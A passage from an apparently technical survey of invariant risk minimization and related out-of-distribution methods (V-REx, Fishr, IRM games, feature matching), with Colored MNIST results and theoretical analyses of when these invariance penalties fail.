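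The invariance constraint distinguishes colour from shape because the right level of confidence in colour differs between environments. The network outputs a *logit*, a number whose logistic function is the probability of label 1. For a feature that matches the label with probability $p$, the best logit has size $\log(p/(1-p))$. This is 1.39 for colour in the first training environment and 2.20 in the second, but 1.10 for shape in both. A network that relies on colour must use a compromise between its two values, which makes it too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. The IRMv1 penalty measures this mismatch. A network that relies on shape can have a penalty of zero.

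The table gives the accuracies, with means and standard deviations over ten runs for the trained networks.

| Predictor | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

The greyscale model is a useful reference point because its inputs contain no colour, so it is invariant to colour by construction. IRM came within about six percentage points of its test accuracy, with only the division of the data into two environments to indicate that colour was the problem.

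IRM did not achieve perfect invariance. A network that ignored colour completely would be equally accurate in training and at test, as the greyscale model nearly is, but IRM's accuracy was about four points lower at test. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the true frequency of label 1 against the network's logit, the environments' curves were much closer together than under ERM, but diverged at extreme logits. They suspect that too few images have such logits for the penalty to detect small differences there.

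ERM reaches 87.4% training accuracy. Colour and shape together allow at most 85% on average over the two training environments, so the network must have memorised some of the random label flips. This memorisation makes a penalty introduced late in training useless.

Colored MNIST is an easy case in some respects. The distribution of digits is the same in all three environments, so a method that matches the distribution of features within each label could in principle solve it equally well. That method would fail if some digits were more common in one environment than in another. The spurious feature is also a single binary attribute whose strength varies by design.

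IRM's training accuracy is almost 17 points lower than ERM's, as it should be when the most predictive feature is spurious. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-wrote the original IRM work, argues more generally that a model of the true process behind the data can have a higher training error than a model of the data's spurious correlations, and that invariance is therefore a better sign of truth than likelihood.

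But developers normally choose settings like $\lambda$ by checking accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, and on Colored MNIST a network that uses colour does better on that check. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ways of choosing the settings. When they were chosen using held-out data from the training environments, IRM's accuracy in the environment with reversed colours was 10.1%, against 10.0% for ERM. When they were chosen using held-out data from the test environment, IRM's accuracy was 65.2%. Tuning on the test environment has been standard practice for this dataset. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* reports following it, and the developer of the independent reproduction stopped training when test accuracy looked acceptable, because they could find no principled rule based on the training environments alone. The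 66.9% is therefore good evidence that the IRMv1 penalty can lead a network to a mostly invariant solution, but much weaker evidence that someone without data from the test environment would find the settings needed to reach it.

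## Other ways to penalise differences between environments

IRMv1 uses a gradient to measure how far a predictor is from invariance. Several other methods add a penalty to the average risk or impose a similar constraint, but they equalise something else across environments, such as the risks themselves, the spread of the training gradients or the distribution of the features. Some need less computation than IRMv1 or are easier to train. Most of them fail when the quantity they equalise should differ between environments.

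### Equal risks

V-REx, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalises the variance of the risks across the $m$ training environments:

$$\min_f\ \sum_{e} R^e(f) + \beta\,\operatorname{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big).$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ERM, and as $\beta$ grows the risks have to become equal. The penalty adds almost no computation, because training already produces the risks and their variance involves no second derivatives.

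The idea comes from worst-case training, which minimises the largest weighted average of the risks, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. Krueger and colleagues allow negative weights, down to some minimum $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\ \sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f) \;=\; (1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R^e(f) + \lambda_{\min}\sum_e R^e(f).$$

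The two sides are equal because the maximum gives every environment the minimum weight and puts all the remaining weight on the environment with the highest risk.

In Colored MNIST, negative weights change which predictor worst-case training chooses. A predictor that uses only colour has training error rates of 20% and 10%, while a perfect shape predictor has 25% in both environments, so ordinary worst-case training chooses colour. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ the weights are 2 and −1, which raises the colour predictor's error to $2\times20-10=30\%$ and leaves the shape predictor's at 25%. These weights correspond to an environment where colour disagrees with the label on 30% of images, which no mixture of the training environments could produce. Weights of 8 and −7 give 90%, which matches the test environment. In other problems, negative weights can imply negative probabilities for some inputs,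 so an extrapolated environment may be impossible.

With two environments, the min-max objective equals the average risk plus $(\tfrac12-\lambda_{\min})\,|R^1-R^2|$. The variance of two risks is $(R^1-R^2)^2/4$, so V-REx replaces the absolute difference with a squared one. The squared difference makes training more stable because its gradient shrinks smoothly as the risks approach each other. With more than two environments the two penalties are less alike, but both force the risks to be equal as the penalty weight goes to infinity.

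Krueger and colleagues compared the methods on Colored MNIST, using the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned for IRM. They report a test accuracy of 68.7% for V-REx, 66.1% for the min-max form and 66.9% for IRM. Ordinary worst-case training reached 22.3%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from extrapolating.

V-REx can also help when the mix of inputs differs between environments. Krueger and colleagues made versions of Colored MNIST in which the classes, the individual digits or the shades of colour were unevenly distributed, and tried 340 random settings for each level of imbalance. When the imbalance was strong, IRM never did better than guessing. V-REx did, but only in 4.4% of settings for class imbalance, 23.7% for digit imbalance and 2.0% for colour imbalance.

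Equal risks can also identify causes. In a linear model whose inputs include all the causes of $Y$, three different interventions on each input are enough, provided the noise in $Y$ is the same in every environment. Suppose a predictor has a wrong weight on some input, and an intervention fixes that input at a value $x$. The risk is then a quadratic function of $x$, so it can match the risk in the unmodified environment for at most two values of $x$, and a third value reveals the error.

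### When one environment is harder

The condition on the noise matters a great deal. In the regression example from the first two sections, the causal predictor's risk equals the noise variance $s$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Its risks therefore have a variance of 25, while ERM's have a variance of 0.0004. The risk of a predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ is

$$R = s\big[(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2\big]+b^2,$$

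and this is the same for both values of $s$ only if $b=1$ and $a=0$. Exactly equal risks thus require the predictor to use only $X_2$, the spurious feature. This predictor has a risk of 1 in both training environments and 81 in the environment that reverses $X_2$. Increasing $\beta$ makes matters worse.

Krueger and colleagues also found in their own simulations that V-REx did badly when the noise in $Y$ varied between environments, while IRM did well. A risk can be high because the model still has something to learn or because only noise remains, and the variance of the risks doesn't distinguish the two.

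V-REx can also fail even when the relation between the stable feature and the label is the same in every environment. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, give the example of hospitals with different proportions of smokers. Smoking may have the same relation to lung cancer in every hospital, but if diagnoses are harder to predict for smokers, the model's average loss will be higher in hospitals with a larger proportion of smokers, and V-REx will penalise that difference.

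Suppose a shape predictor is wrong on 10% of easy digits and 40% of hard ones. One environment has 80% easy digits and the other has 20%. The predictor has an error of 16% in the first and 34% in the second, so V-REx penalises it.

Weighted risk invariance corrects for this by weighting each example according to how common its stable features are in the *other* environment:

$$R^{i,j}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[p_j(X_{\text{stable}})\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big], \qquad \text{penalty}=\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\big(R^{i,j}(f)-R^{j,i}(f)\big)^2.$$

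Here $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over environment $i$, and $p_j$ is the density of the stable features in environment $j$. In the digit example, the weighted error is $0.8\times0.2\times0.1+0.2\times0.8\times0.4=0.08$ in both environments, so the penalty is zero. The reweighting works in general because both weighted risks contain the same product of densities, $p_i\,p_j$. For linear regression, Wong and colleagues prove that a predictor with equal weighted risks puts no weight on spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the reweighted environments are not redundant.

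They tested the method on a version of Colored MNIST in which the label noise depends on the digit. The table gives test accuracies, with settings chosen on held-out data from the test environment.

| Method | Same mix of digits (%) | Different mix of digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| IRM | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1 | 74.7 |

The method needs the density of the stable features, but finding those features is the problem it is meant to solve. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between fitting a density model for each environment to the network's current features and retraining the predictor with those densities held fixed. They do not guarantee that this converges. They trained all the methods on the same precomputed features from five real image datasets, and their method averaged 62.5% accuracy, against 62.0% for ERM and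 61.0% for V-REx.

Reweighting doesn't fix the regression example either. It requires the label to have the same distribution given the stable features in every environment, but in that example the noise variance for a given value of $X_1$ is twice as large in one environment as in the other. IRM is still the better choice there because it only requires the label's expected value given those features to match.

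### Equal optimal classifiers, as a game

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, keep IRM's original condition, that one classifier should be optimal in every environment, but reach it without a gradient penalty. Each environment $e$ has its own classifier $w^e$, and the model predicts with their average on top of a shared representation:

$$\bar w = \frac1m\sum_{e} w^e.$$

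Training changes each $w^e$ in turn to reduce the averaged model's risk in environment $e$, while the other classifiers stay fixed. The classifiers are at a *Nash equilibrium* when changing any one of them alone cannot reduce the risk in its own environment.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages at these equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors. This is because any environment $e$ can change the average to any other classifier $w'$ by setting $w^e = m w' - \sum_{q\neq e} w^q$. If $w'$ had a lower risk in that environment, the original classifiers would not have been an equilibrium. The proof requires the class of classifiers to contain all sums and multiples of its members, but the classifiers don't have to be linear.

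In the regression example, the game converges immediately if the representation keeps only $X_1$, because the same weight is best in every environment. If it keeps both $X_1$ and $X_2$, each environment's update moves the average towards that environment's optimum, and the individual weights move apart by about 0.09 per round without converging.

Neural networks show a similar back-and-forth. On a coloured dataset of clothing images, training accuracy eventually swung between about 88% and 75%, as one environment's classifier relied on colour and the other's cancelled it out. Ahuja and colleagues stop training in the low-accuracy phase, when the model uses colour least, with a threshold they choose by looking at the training curve. This rule works only for someone who already suspects that the higher accuracy comes from a spurious feature. In addition, no known procedure is guaranteed to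 reach an equilibrium in games of this kind.

The main gain was more consistent results between runs. On Colored MNIST, the better of two versions of the game reached 59.9% test accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, while IRM reached 62.8% with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. On the clothing images, the best version reached 70.2% (standard deviation 1.5 points) and IRM reached 55.3% (12.4 points). On two further datasets, the game's average was about two points below IRM's, again with a much smaller spread.

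### Equal gradients

Every training example has its own gradient, which is the direction in which it would push the network's weights. Some methods require the *average* gradient to agree across environments. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, match the variance of the gradients instead. For each environment they compute a vector $v_e$, which holds the variance of the individual gradients for each weight, and add the penalty

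$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_e \|v_e-\bar v\|^2, \qquad \bar v=\frac1m\sum_e v_e.$$

Fishr also brings the risks in different environments closer together. For the standard classification loss, the gradient with respect to the final layer's bias is the predicted probability minus the label. When the average gradient is zero, its variance is the mean squared error, so this part of the penalty is a version of V-REx. On Colored MNIST, Fishr reduced the squared difference between the two training risks from 0.01 under ERM to 0.000004. The gradient variance also approximates the curvature of the loss, so matching it makes small changes in the weights more likely to have similar effects in all environments.

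Storing a separate gradient for every example and every weight would take too much memory in a large network. Ramé and colleagues therefore use only the final layer's gradients in their larger experiments, which added 2.7% to the training time on one dataset and 6.5% on a bigger one. They also smooth the variances over successive batches, because estimates from a single batch are noisy.

With IRM's settings, Fishr reached 71.2% on the Colored MNIST test environment, compared with 65.6% for IRM and 67.2% for V-REx in the same code. Across seven image datasets, including another version of Colored MNIST, Fishr averaged 70.8% and ERM averaged 68.7% when settings were chosen using data from the test environment. Most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, since the averages without it are 71.1% and 70.5%.

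Like V-REx, Fishr depends on the noise being similar in all environments. At the causal predictor in the regression example, the gradient's variance is 400 in one environment and 1,600 in the other, so Fishr heavily penalises the correct answer.

### Equal feature distributions

Distribution matching, the older approach mentioned in the first section, needs a way to measure how much the features differ between environments. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a kernel $k$, a function that gives a high value to similar feature vectors:

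$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,u)].$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the features of two random examples from one environment, and $u$ and $u'$ are the features of two random examples from the other. The distance is zero if pairs from different environments are as similar on average as pairs from the same environment. The usual estimate compares every pair in a batch, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size. CORAL, a simpler related method, compares only the covariances of the features.

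*Adversarial domain training* measures the difference with a second network, which learns to predict the environment from the features while the feature extractor learns to make those predictions fail. When the predictions are no better than chance, the features carry no information about the environment that the second network can detect.

These methods match $P(\text{features})$, whereas IRM targets $P(\text{label}\mid\text{features})$, and a representation can satisfy either condition without the other. On Colored MNIST, red and green are about equally common in both training environments. A representation that keeps only colour has almost the same distribution in each, so a penalty on $P(\text{features})$ is close to zero even though colour predicts the label better in one environment than in the other. In the seven-dataset comparison by Ramé and colleagues, adversarial training reached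 57.0% on Colored MNIST and CORAL 58.6%, close to ERM's 57.8%. MMD reached 63.3% and IRM 67.7%.

Matching the distributions of representations across environments can also rule out an accurate classifier. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one input variable. In the first environment, the input is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half of that range. In the second, the input is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is correct in both environments. But if the representation adds 1 to the inputs of the first environment and subtracts 1 from those of the second, both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so they match exactly. The two environments then have opposite labels at every point, so the error rates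 of any classifier that uses this representation add up to 100%.

If both environments had labels, the risk term would reveal this failure. Zhao and colleagues study *domain adaptation*, where the second environment has no labels, so the training risk is low even though the model is wrong on every example there.

Labels don't remove the problem when one class is more common in one environment than in the other. If the features have identical distributions, any classifier predicts label 1 equally often in both environments. If the true rates are 30% and 70%, the classifier's two error rates must add up to at least 40%, however good the features were before matching. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version of this bound. Their experiments on three digit datasets with different label frequencies fit the theory: accuracy in the new environment rose for fewer than ten iterations of adversarial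 training, then slowly fell. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls matching features in this way "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

But when classes are about equally common everywhere and environments differ mainly in style, matching may help somewhat and do little harm. CORAL had the second-best average accuracy in the seven-dataset comparison, at 69.2%. MMD was less reliable, scoring 23.5% on the largest dataset compared with 41.3% for ERM.

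### Changes to the IRMv1 penalty

Two recent lines of work keep IRMv1's gradient but change how the penalty uses it. One builds on Lai and Wang's total-variation version of IRM, which replaces squares with absolute values. Let $g_e$ be the derivative of environment $e$'s risk with respect to the dummy classifier. IRMv1 in effect averages $g_e^2$ over the environments, while Lai and Wang's version averages $|g_e|$ and squares the result. Derivatives of 2 and 2 give a penalty of 4 under both, but derivatives of 4 and 0 give 8 under IRMv1 and 4 under Lai and Wang's version. Their version adds no extra penalty when the violation is concentrated in one environment.

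Lai and Wang also argued that the penalty weight should depend on the representation, but gave no practical way to do this. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) uses a second network that takes the feature extractor's parameters as input and outputs the weight $\lambda$. This network is trained to maximise the penalty term, while the feature extractor is trained to minimise the whole objective.

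The table gives average test accuracies over ten runs for four tasks with known environments. The columns separate the effect of absolute values from that of a learned $\lambda$.

| Task | IRM (%) | Absolute values (%) | Learned $\lambda$ (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| Smiles in celebrity photos | 76.3 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 79.5 |
| Land cover from satellites | 64.7 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 66.7 |
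| Income from census data | 82.6 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the learned weight. The standard deviations range from 0.7 to 2.6 points, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

The second network can take a lot of memory and computation. For a standard image network with about 11 million parameters, the first layer of the weight-setting network has 32 units, each connected to every parameter, so that layer alone has more than 350 million weights. Wang and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, but the proof relies on step lengths that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Such steps make training converge even if the solution is poor, so the theorem doesn't establish that the algorithm finds a good one.

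Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, address the IRMv1 penalty's tendency to vanish when a large network fits its training data. They prove that if the training risks sum to at most $\delta$, the penalty in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the risk's derivative can change. The vanishing penalty is a particular problem when the training environments are similar, because a spurious feature can then give a low risk, and so a low penalty, in all of them.

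Their remedy is to apply the extrapolation idea behind V-REx to the penalty. This requires a quantity that is linear in the data distribution, so that a weighted sum over environments equals its value on the corresponding mixture. The IRMv1 penalty is not linear, because it squares an average. Yoshida and Slavakis square each example's derivative first and then take the average:

$$J_e=\mathbb{E}_e\big[(\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(X),Y))^2\big].$$

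They then replace the IRMv1 penalty with either the min-max form over extrapolated mixtures of the $J_e$ or the sum of the $J_e$ plus a multiple of their variance.

One set of simulations, with five causes and five effects, made the two training environments increasingly alike. At medium similarity, the mean squared error of the weights on the causes was 0.80 for IRMv1, 0.50 for the variance form and 0.22 for the min-max form. With the most similar environments, the errors rose to 1.42, 1.15 and 1.01, so extrapolation only partly made up for the missing diversity.

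On four image datasets with a larger network, the variance form raised IRMv1's average accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3%, while the min-max form lowered it to 68.0%. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the drop to abrupt changes in which environment has the largest penalty, which make a large network hard to train. Most of the variance form's gain came from Colored MNIST, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the variance form reached 75.9%, below ERM's 76.7%.

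The drawback of squaring before averaging is that $J_e$ equals the original IRMv1 penalty plus the variance of the individual derivatives, the same noise term that the two-minibatch estimate of IRMv1 removes. At the causal predictor in the regression example, $J_e$ consists entirely of this noise. Yoshida and Slavakis gave $Y$ the same amount of noise in every environment of their simulations, so their results don't show how much the noise term in $J_e$ matters.

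| Method | Quantity equalised | Information needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | Risk | Environment of each example | One environment is noisier or harder |
| Weighted risk invariance | Risk after reweighting | Also the density of the stable features | Poor density estimates, or noise that changes for the same input |
| IRM games | Optimal classifier | Environment of each example, and when to stop | Training oscillates |
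| Fishr | Variance of the gradients | Environment of each example | One environment is noisier |
| MMD, CORAL, adversarial training | Distribution of the features | Environment of each example, but no class labels for the penalty | Class frequencies differ, or the spurious feature is equally common everywhere |
| Total-variation IRM | Optimal classifier, through absolute gradients | Environment of each example | Environments too similar, or a costly network for the penalty weight |
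| Extrapolated IRMv1 penalty | Average squared gradient per example | Environment of each example | Noisy labels, or unstable training in the min-max form |

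## Where invariance penalties fail in theory and on benchmarks

The IRM paper gave a theorem for linear models and a good result on Colored MNIST. Over the next three years, several groups found conditions under which IRM fails in small linear models, flexible non-linear models and ordinary neural networks. Most of these failures also affect related methods such as V-REx.

### More spurious features than environments

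*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a classification problem with Gaussian features. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The stable features have mean $y\mu_c$ in every environment, while the spurious features have mean $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ changes with the environment. The model's input is a one-to-one function of all these features. The paper assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective and not from sampling error.

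If the function is linear and there are more training environments than spurious dimensions, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. If the function is linear but the environments don't outnumber the spurious dimensions, and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so minimizing risk under the IRM constraint gives the wrong solution.

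For example, suppose there are two training environments and two spurious features, each with variance 1. The features have means $y$ and 0 in one environment, and 0 and $y$ in the other. IRM rejects each feature alone, because the best weight on it is 2 in one environment and 0 in the other. But their sum has mean $y$ and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 1 in both and IRM accepts it. The example also includes a stable feature with mean $y/2$ and variance 1. The last column of the table is for a new environment where the spurious features have means $-y$ and 0.

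| Features used | Error in both training environments | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 31% | 31% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 24% | 76% |
| Both | 19% | 61% |

All three predictors satisfy the constraint, and IRM picks the last because it has the lowest training risk. A third training environment would rule out the sum, unless that environment's two means also happened to add up to $y$.

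Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a certain number of environments is sufficient. Rosenfeld and colleagues need fewer in their model, but they also prove that this smaller number is necessary. This is a problem for images, which may have thousands of spurious dimensions and usually come from a handful of sources. The result is consistent with the earlier regressions in which IRM handled ten effects with three environments. Those environments differed in the amount of noise, and in the two-variable version the spurious combination that passed the test was useless for prediction, so IRM's objective did not favor keeping it.

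Some later methods need fewer environments because they assume more about the data. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Chen and others that assumes the spurious features have a low-dimensional structure. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the dimension. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang et al., 2022) estimates the space of stable features directly, which avoids IRM's difficult optimisation problem and guarantees convergence. The paper reports better results than IRM on synthetic benchmarks.

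### Predictors that change away from the training data

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that has almost no IRM penalty but still relies on spurious features in new environments.

The construction relies on the fact that nearly all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie at about the same distance from the mean. With 1,000 spurious features of variance 1, that distance is about 32. The construction places a ball of radius 39 around the mean of each class in each training environment. The predictor uses only the stable features inside these balls and all the features outside them, as ERM would.

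The theorem's bound implies that at most about three in $10^{14}$ training samples fall outside the balls, so no realistic dataset would contain an example that distinguishes the predictor from the invariant one. The penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so it is practically zero. The predictor also tends to have a lower risk than the invariant one on those rare samples, so it may even do better on the training objective.

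In a new environment whose mean is far from all the training means, nearly every sample falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the relation between the spurious features and the label reverses strongly enough in that environment, the predictor's error rate can be about 97%.

This theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) object in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that the predictor's output jumps at the edge of each ball, and that it's unclear whether trained neural networks ever behave this way. The example also requires environments that barely overlap. It would defeat nearly any training objective, because an average over the training data doesn't constrain a flexible function where there are no data. The example therefore shows that IRM offers no guarantee for unrestricted functions, but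 it reveals little about how much IRM helps a particular network.

A guarantee therefore needs assumptions about how the data arise. In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) assume that hidden variables generate the input in the same way in every environment, and that there are no unobserved common causes. They also assume that the distribution of the hidden variables, given the label and the environment, belongs to the exponential family, a broad family of standard distributions. Under these conditions, they prove that a method can recover the hidden variables up to simple transformations and identify which ones directly cause the label. The method then fits a classifier on those causes alone. The result covers non-linear models, but its assumptions are hard to check for photographs or text.

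### Two binary features

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, by Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, describes a failure that does not depend on high-dimensional geometry. It reduces Colored MNIST to two binary features. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Shape disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in every environment, and colour disagrees with probability $\beta$, which depends on the environment.

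IRM correctly ignores colour with the original settings, $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0.1$ and $0.2$. Kamath and colleagues change the settings to $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.2$ and $0.25$, which makes shape the more reliable feature in both training environments. The table lists the outputs for a shape of $+1$, with half the squared error as the loss. The outputs change sign when both features do. "Linear IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as the penalty weight $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

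| Predictor | Output if colour agrees with shape | Output if colour disagrees | Loss, $\beta=0.2$ | Loss, $\beta=0.25$ | Loss, $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM depends on colour even more than ERM does, and has a higher loss when the correlation between colour and the label reverses. Raising $\lambda$ makes this worse, because it moves the solution smoothly from the ERM predictor to the linear IRM predictor.

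The cause is the simplification that makes IRMv1 practical. Full IRM allows any classifier on top of the representation, so it requires the expected label for each output value to be the same in every environment. When shape and colour are both $+1$, the expected label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other. When shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$, it is 0.385 and 0.5. Both values differ between environments, so full IRM rejects any predictor that distinguishes the two cases.

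IRMv1 only checks whether multiplying all the outputs by one number would reduce the risk. The linear IRM predictor is slightly too confident when the features agree (0.96) and not confident enough when they disagree (0.29). Scaling the outputs up would reduce the risk when the features disagree and increase it by the same amount when they agree, so the derivative is zero in both environments.

More environments don't remove this solution. Write $u$ for the output when the features agree and $v$ for the output when they disagree. For a fixed $\alpha$ the IRMv1 condition is linear in $\beta$, so two environments already impose everything that a thousand would. Subtracting one environment's condition from the other's gives

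$$(u-v)\big(1-(1-2\alpha)(u+v)\big)=0.$$

Solutions satisfy either $u=v$, which means the predictor ignores colour, or $u+v=1/(1-2\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the second case gives $u+v=1.25$, and the other condition then gives outputs of 0.96 and 0.29, in either order. With $\alpha=0.25$, that condition has no real solutions. The extra solutions exist only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.146, so the problem could not have appeared on the standard version of Colored MNIST, which has 25% label noise. Additional environments can still change which solution has the lowest risk. It is the invariant predictor if the average $\beta$ is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

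The damage here affects confidence but not accuracy. ERM, full IRM and linear IRM all predict the class that the shape indicates, so they are right 90% of the time in every environment. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with these noise levels, using 100 random choices of settings. In theory, IRMv1 should have done worse than ERM, but the two had about the same test loss, so IRMv1 only lost its usual advantage. A network that processed shape and colour separately showed the failure more clearly.

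Accuracy can hide this kind of failure, so *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) compares IRM variants by how well their predicted probabilities match actual frequencies in new environments.

Two papers try to fix the relaxation. Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, keep the original two-level problem. Their method takes a gradient step on one environment, measures the updated model's risk on the others, and changes the starting parameters to lower that risk. They report better results than IRMv1, but the method has to differentiate through the inner step. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reverses IRM's condition, requiring the average prediction for each true label to be the same in every environment. On one regression task, IRMv1 had a test risk of 1.00 with a simple penalty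 and 0.62 with the augmented Lagrangian, a more careful optimisation method. The reversed condition, also with the augmented Lagrangian, reached 0.46, the same as a model trained without the spurious correlation. On one version of Colored MNIST, it improved on IRMv1 by much less (0.64 against 0.69, where the ideal was 0.58).

### When the stable features determine the label

In Colored MNIST, colour carries information about the label that shape lacks, but incidental features in most datasets labelled by people carry no such extra information. An annotator labels an image "cow" by looking at the animal, so once its shape is known, the pasture adds no information about the label.

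*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls such stable features *fully informative* and shows that, for classification, both ERM and IRM fail in this case unless the environments overlap enough. For example, a stable feature might be 0 or 1 and always equal the label, while a spurious feature is also 0 or 1 and usually matches it. A classifier with weight 1 on the stable feature and ½ on the spurious one, and a threshold halfway between the two classes, makes no errors in any environment of this kind. No other classifier could do better, so it satisfies the IRM constraint for the error rate, even with infinitely many environments. But if the spurious feature takes the value $-1$ in a new environment, the classifier misclassifies examples of class 1.

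Success therefore depends on whether new environments contain new feature values. ERM and IRM both work if the combinations of stable and spurious features all appeared in training, but both fail if the spurious features can move outside their training range. If the stable features can also move outside their range, and the training classes have a gap between them, no algorithm can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit through the gap and the data don't determine which one is right. Linear regression doesn't have this last problem, because a line fitted in one range determines the values everywhere else.

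Ahuja and colleagues' remedy uses the *information bottleneck*, the principle that a representation should keep as little information about the input as it can while still predicting the label. In the example, suppose the spurious feature matches the stable one 90% of the time. A representation with both features has an entropy (a measure of information) of 1.02, while the stable feature alone has 0.69 and is just as accurate. The bottleneck therefore drops the spurious feature. Entropy is hard to optimise, so in practice they penalise the variance of the output, which limits it:

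$$\sum_e\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2+\gamma\operatorname{Var}(\Phi)\Big).$$

The bottleneck can't replace the invariance penalty. When the stable features are only partly informative, a spurious feature may be simpler and more predictive than they are, and compression alone would keep it. In theory, the combined objective works whether the stable features are fully or partly informative. The table gives error rates on two sets of synthetic tasks.

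| Stable features | Environments | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully informative | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |
| Partly informative | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Partly informative | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% |

The bottleneck works very well with plain ERM when the stable features are fully informative. The combined objective is meant to be a safe choice when nobody knows whether they are, but it nearly matched the better method in only one of the two six-environment tests. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help in such cases.

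The bottleneck can speed up training even where ERM would eventually find the right classifier. For the two-feature example with 90% agreement, Ahuja and colleagues calculate that when the variance penalty has reduced the spurious weight to 0.1% of the stable weight, ERM's spurious weight is still at least 9% of its stable weight.

### Networks that fit every training example

The failures described so far occur even with unlimited data. Limited data adds another, because real networks often have far more parameters than training examples and can fit every example, including the mislabelled ones. When they do, the gradient penalty vanishes.

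For one example with label $\pm1$ and logit $f$, the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to IRMv1's dummy classifier has size $|f|\,\sigma(-yf)$. When the logit has the correct sign, this is 0.27 for a logit of size 1, 0.03 for size 5 and 0.0005 for size 10. A network that has memorised its training set has large, correct logits on every example, so the derivative is close to zero whether those logits come from shape, colour or a memory of individual images.

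Lin and colleagues give a short proof that a model with zero loss in every training environment satisfies the IRM constraint and minimises the IRMv1 objective, whatever features it uses. The loss can't be negative, so such a model already has the best possible classifier in each environment. The argument also covers V-REx, because risks that are all zero have no variance. A DPO policy that fits every comparison with a very large margin can avoid an invariance penalty in the same way.

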